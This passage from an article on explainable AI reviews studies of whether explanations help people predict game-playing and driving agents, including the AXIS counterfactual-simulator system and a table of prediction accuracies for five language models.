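where V is the agent's score for a square. The *loss in rank* is the number of places between the two squares in the agent's order of preference. The two measures can differ. At the first prediction, the agent's best and second-best squares scored 0.212 and 0.201, so confusing them cost only 0.011. At the second, the same error in rank cost 0.043, about four times as much, because the agent had a clearer favourite.

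When predictions were scored with partial credit, one difference was statistically significant, and it favored the group with no explanations. On the first prediction, that group chose squares that were on average 10.6 places below the agent's choice, compared with 15.4 for a group that saw two charts (p = 0.042). With four predictions to test, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 16% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the charts made predictions worse. Over all four predictions, the group without explanations was 4.4 places off on average, and the groups with explanations were between 3.9 and 5.9 places off.

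The researchers also rescored an earlier experiment in which 124 people predicted which of four areas a tank would attack. Some had seen charts of the rewards the agent expected, or maps of what it paid attention to. The groups did not differ significantly under either exact scoring or partial credit.

With partial credit, the score can measure how well people play the game as well as how well they understand the agent. If the agent is good at the game, it prefers good squares, so a skilled player who knows nothing about it will lose few points. Comparing the results with those of a group that had no explanations removes some of this effect, but positions where the agent prefers a bad move would test understanding better.

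The charts may have failed because they showed how the agent had scored past positions, leaving participants to work out how it would score a new one. One participant who had no charts found it hard to "think like agent Sky", as the study's agent was called. People often predict others by imagining what they would do themselves, which works less well for a program that learned differently from them.

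*Human Control Redressed* (Kandul et al., 2023) also suggests that people may not notice when they fail to understand an agent. Participants guessed whether landings in a spaceship game would succeed. They predicted landings by human players better than landings by an AI agent, and they underestimated the difference. Because they predicted outcomes rather than the pilot's use of the controls, the experiment doesn't show that an AI's individual actions are harder to foresee.

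Predicting an agent is also a different task from working with it. The arrows that helped people work with the agent in Overcooked may not have taught them anything that would help them predict its actions once the arrows were gone.

### Comparing forecasts to find reasons

Two forecasts together can explain more than either does alone. Gyevnár and colleagues use this idea in AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of simulated cars. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, a language model can query a simulator about what would have happened if the car had stayed in its lane, or if another car had not been there. The simulator runs the altered scene forward, and the language model uses the results to choose its next query. After up to ten rounds, the model writes an explanation.

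In one scene, a car cuts in front of a second car and slows down to turn right, and the second car moves to the left lane. A language model that saw only the original scene wrongly explained that the first car had moved ahead and created space. With access to the simulator, the models correctly answered that the second car changed lanes to avoid being slowed down.

The researchers tested the explanations in ten driving scenes with five language models. Another language model, Claude 3.5, took the place of human users and predicted the car's destination and its next action. Without any explanation, it was right about the destination 56% of the time and about the next action 53% of the time. The table shows its accuracy with explanations that the models wrote with and without the simulator:

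| Model that wrote the explanation | Destination, without simulator | Destination, with simulator | Next action, without simulator | Next action, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

On average, the simulator raised accuracy from 52% to 66% on destinations, but only from 53% to 57% on next actions. Destination forecasts improved for four of the five models, and action forecasts improved for two. One would expect this difference if the explanations are mainly about goals, since many different actions can serve the same goal.

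The evidence is tentative. Each percentage has a standard error of about 10 points, and for AXIS the researchers used the explanation from the round Claude had rated highest, which favours the system. An explanation might also give away the answer. If it mentions a car's goal of keeping its speed before a junction, the reader gets a clue to where the car is going without understanding how it drives. Claude may also not respond to explanations as people do. Gyevnár and colleagues found that it marked some down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people might consider unnecessary.

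AXIS also depends on the language model choosing the right queries. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models treated everyone as following the rules and never tested a scene in which someone broke them. They also performed poorly when a building hid the relevant car.

Board games suit this method better than roads do, because the rules are exact and a copy of the agent can respond to any legal position. Lin and colleagues used a similar method in chess. When they removed one of White's pawns, the network favoured the checkmate it had been underrating. Comparing the two forecasts showed that the pawn was a cause of the mistake.

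The same comparison could show whether the forecast purchase explains the Splendor agent's choice of gems. Someone could replace card 17 with a card the agent is unlikely to buy, leave everything else unchanged, and run the agent again. If it takes different gems, the forecast purchase explains the original move. If it takes the same three, card 17 was not needed for that choice, even though the forecast was correct. The agent may have been keeping several purchases open, or it may tend to take those colours early in the game.

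A forecast of an agent's next action explains very little by itself. A forecast of its goal can explain what an action is for, provided that changing the goal's availability changes the action. Forecasts for altered boards can show which cards, pieces or opponents the choice depends on, and a readable surrogate model can summarize many of these dependencies if it stays accurate on those boards. Explaining how the network arrives at its choice requires examining its internal computation.
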